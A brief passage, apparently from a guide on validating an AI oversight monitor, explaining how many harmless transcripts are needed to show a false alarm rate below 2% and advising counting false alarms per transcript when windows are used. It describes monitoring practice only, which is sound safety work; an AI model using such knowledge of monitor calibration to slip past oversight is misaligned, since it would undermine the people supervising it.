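Harmless transcripts are easier to collect. To show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 2%, the operator needs 149 of them with no false alarms. If the monitor reads each transcript in windows, the operator should count false alarms per transcript, to avoid assuming that errors in different windows are independent.
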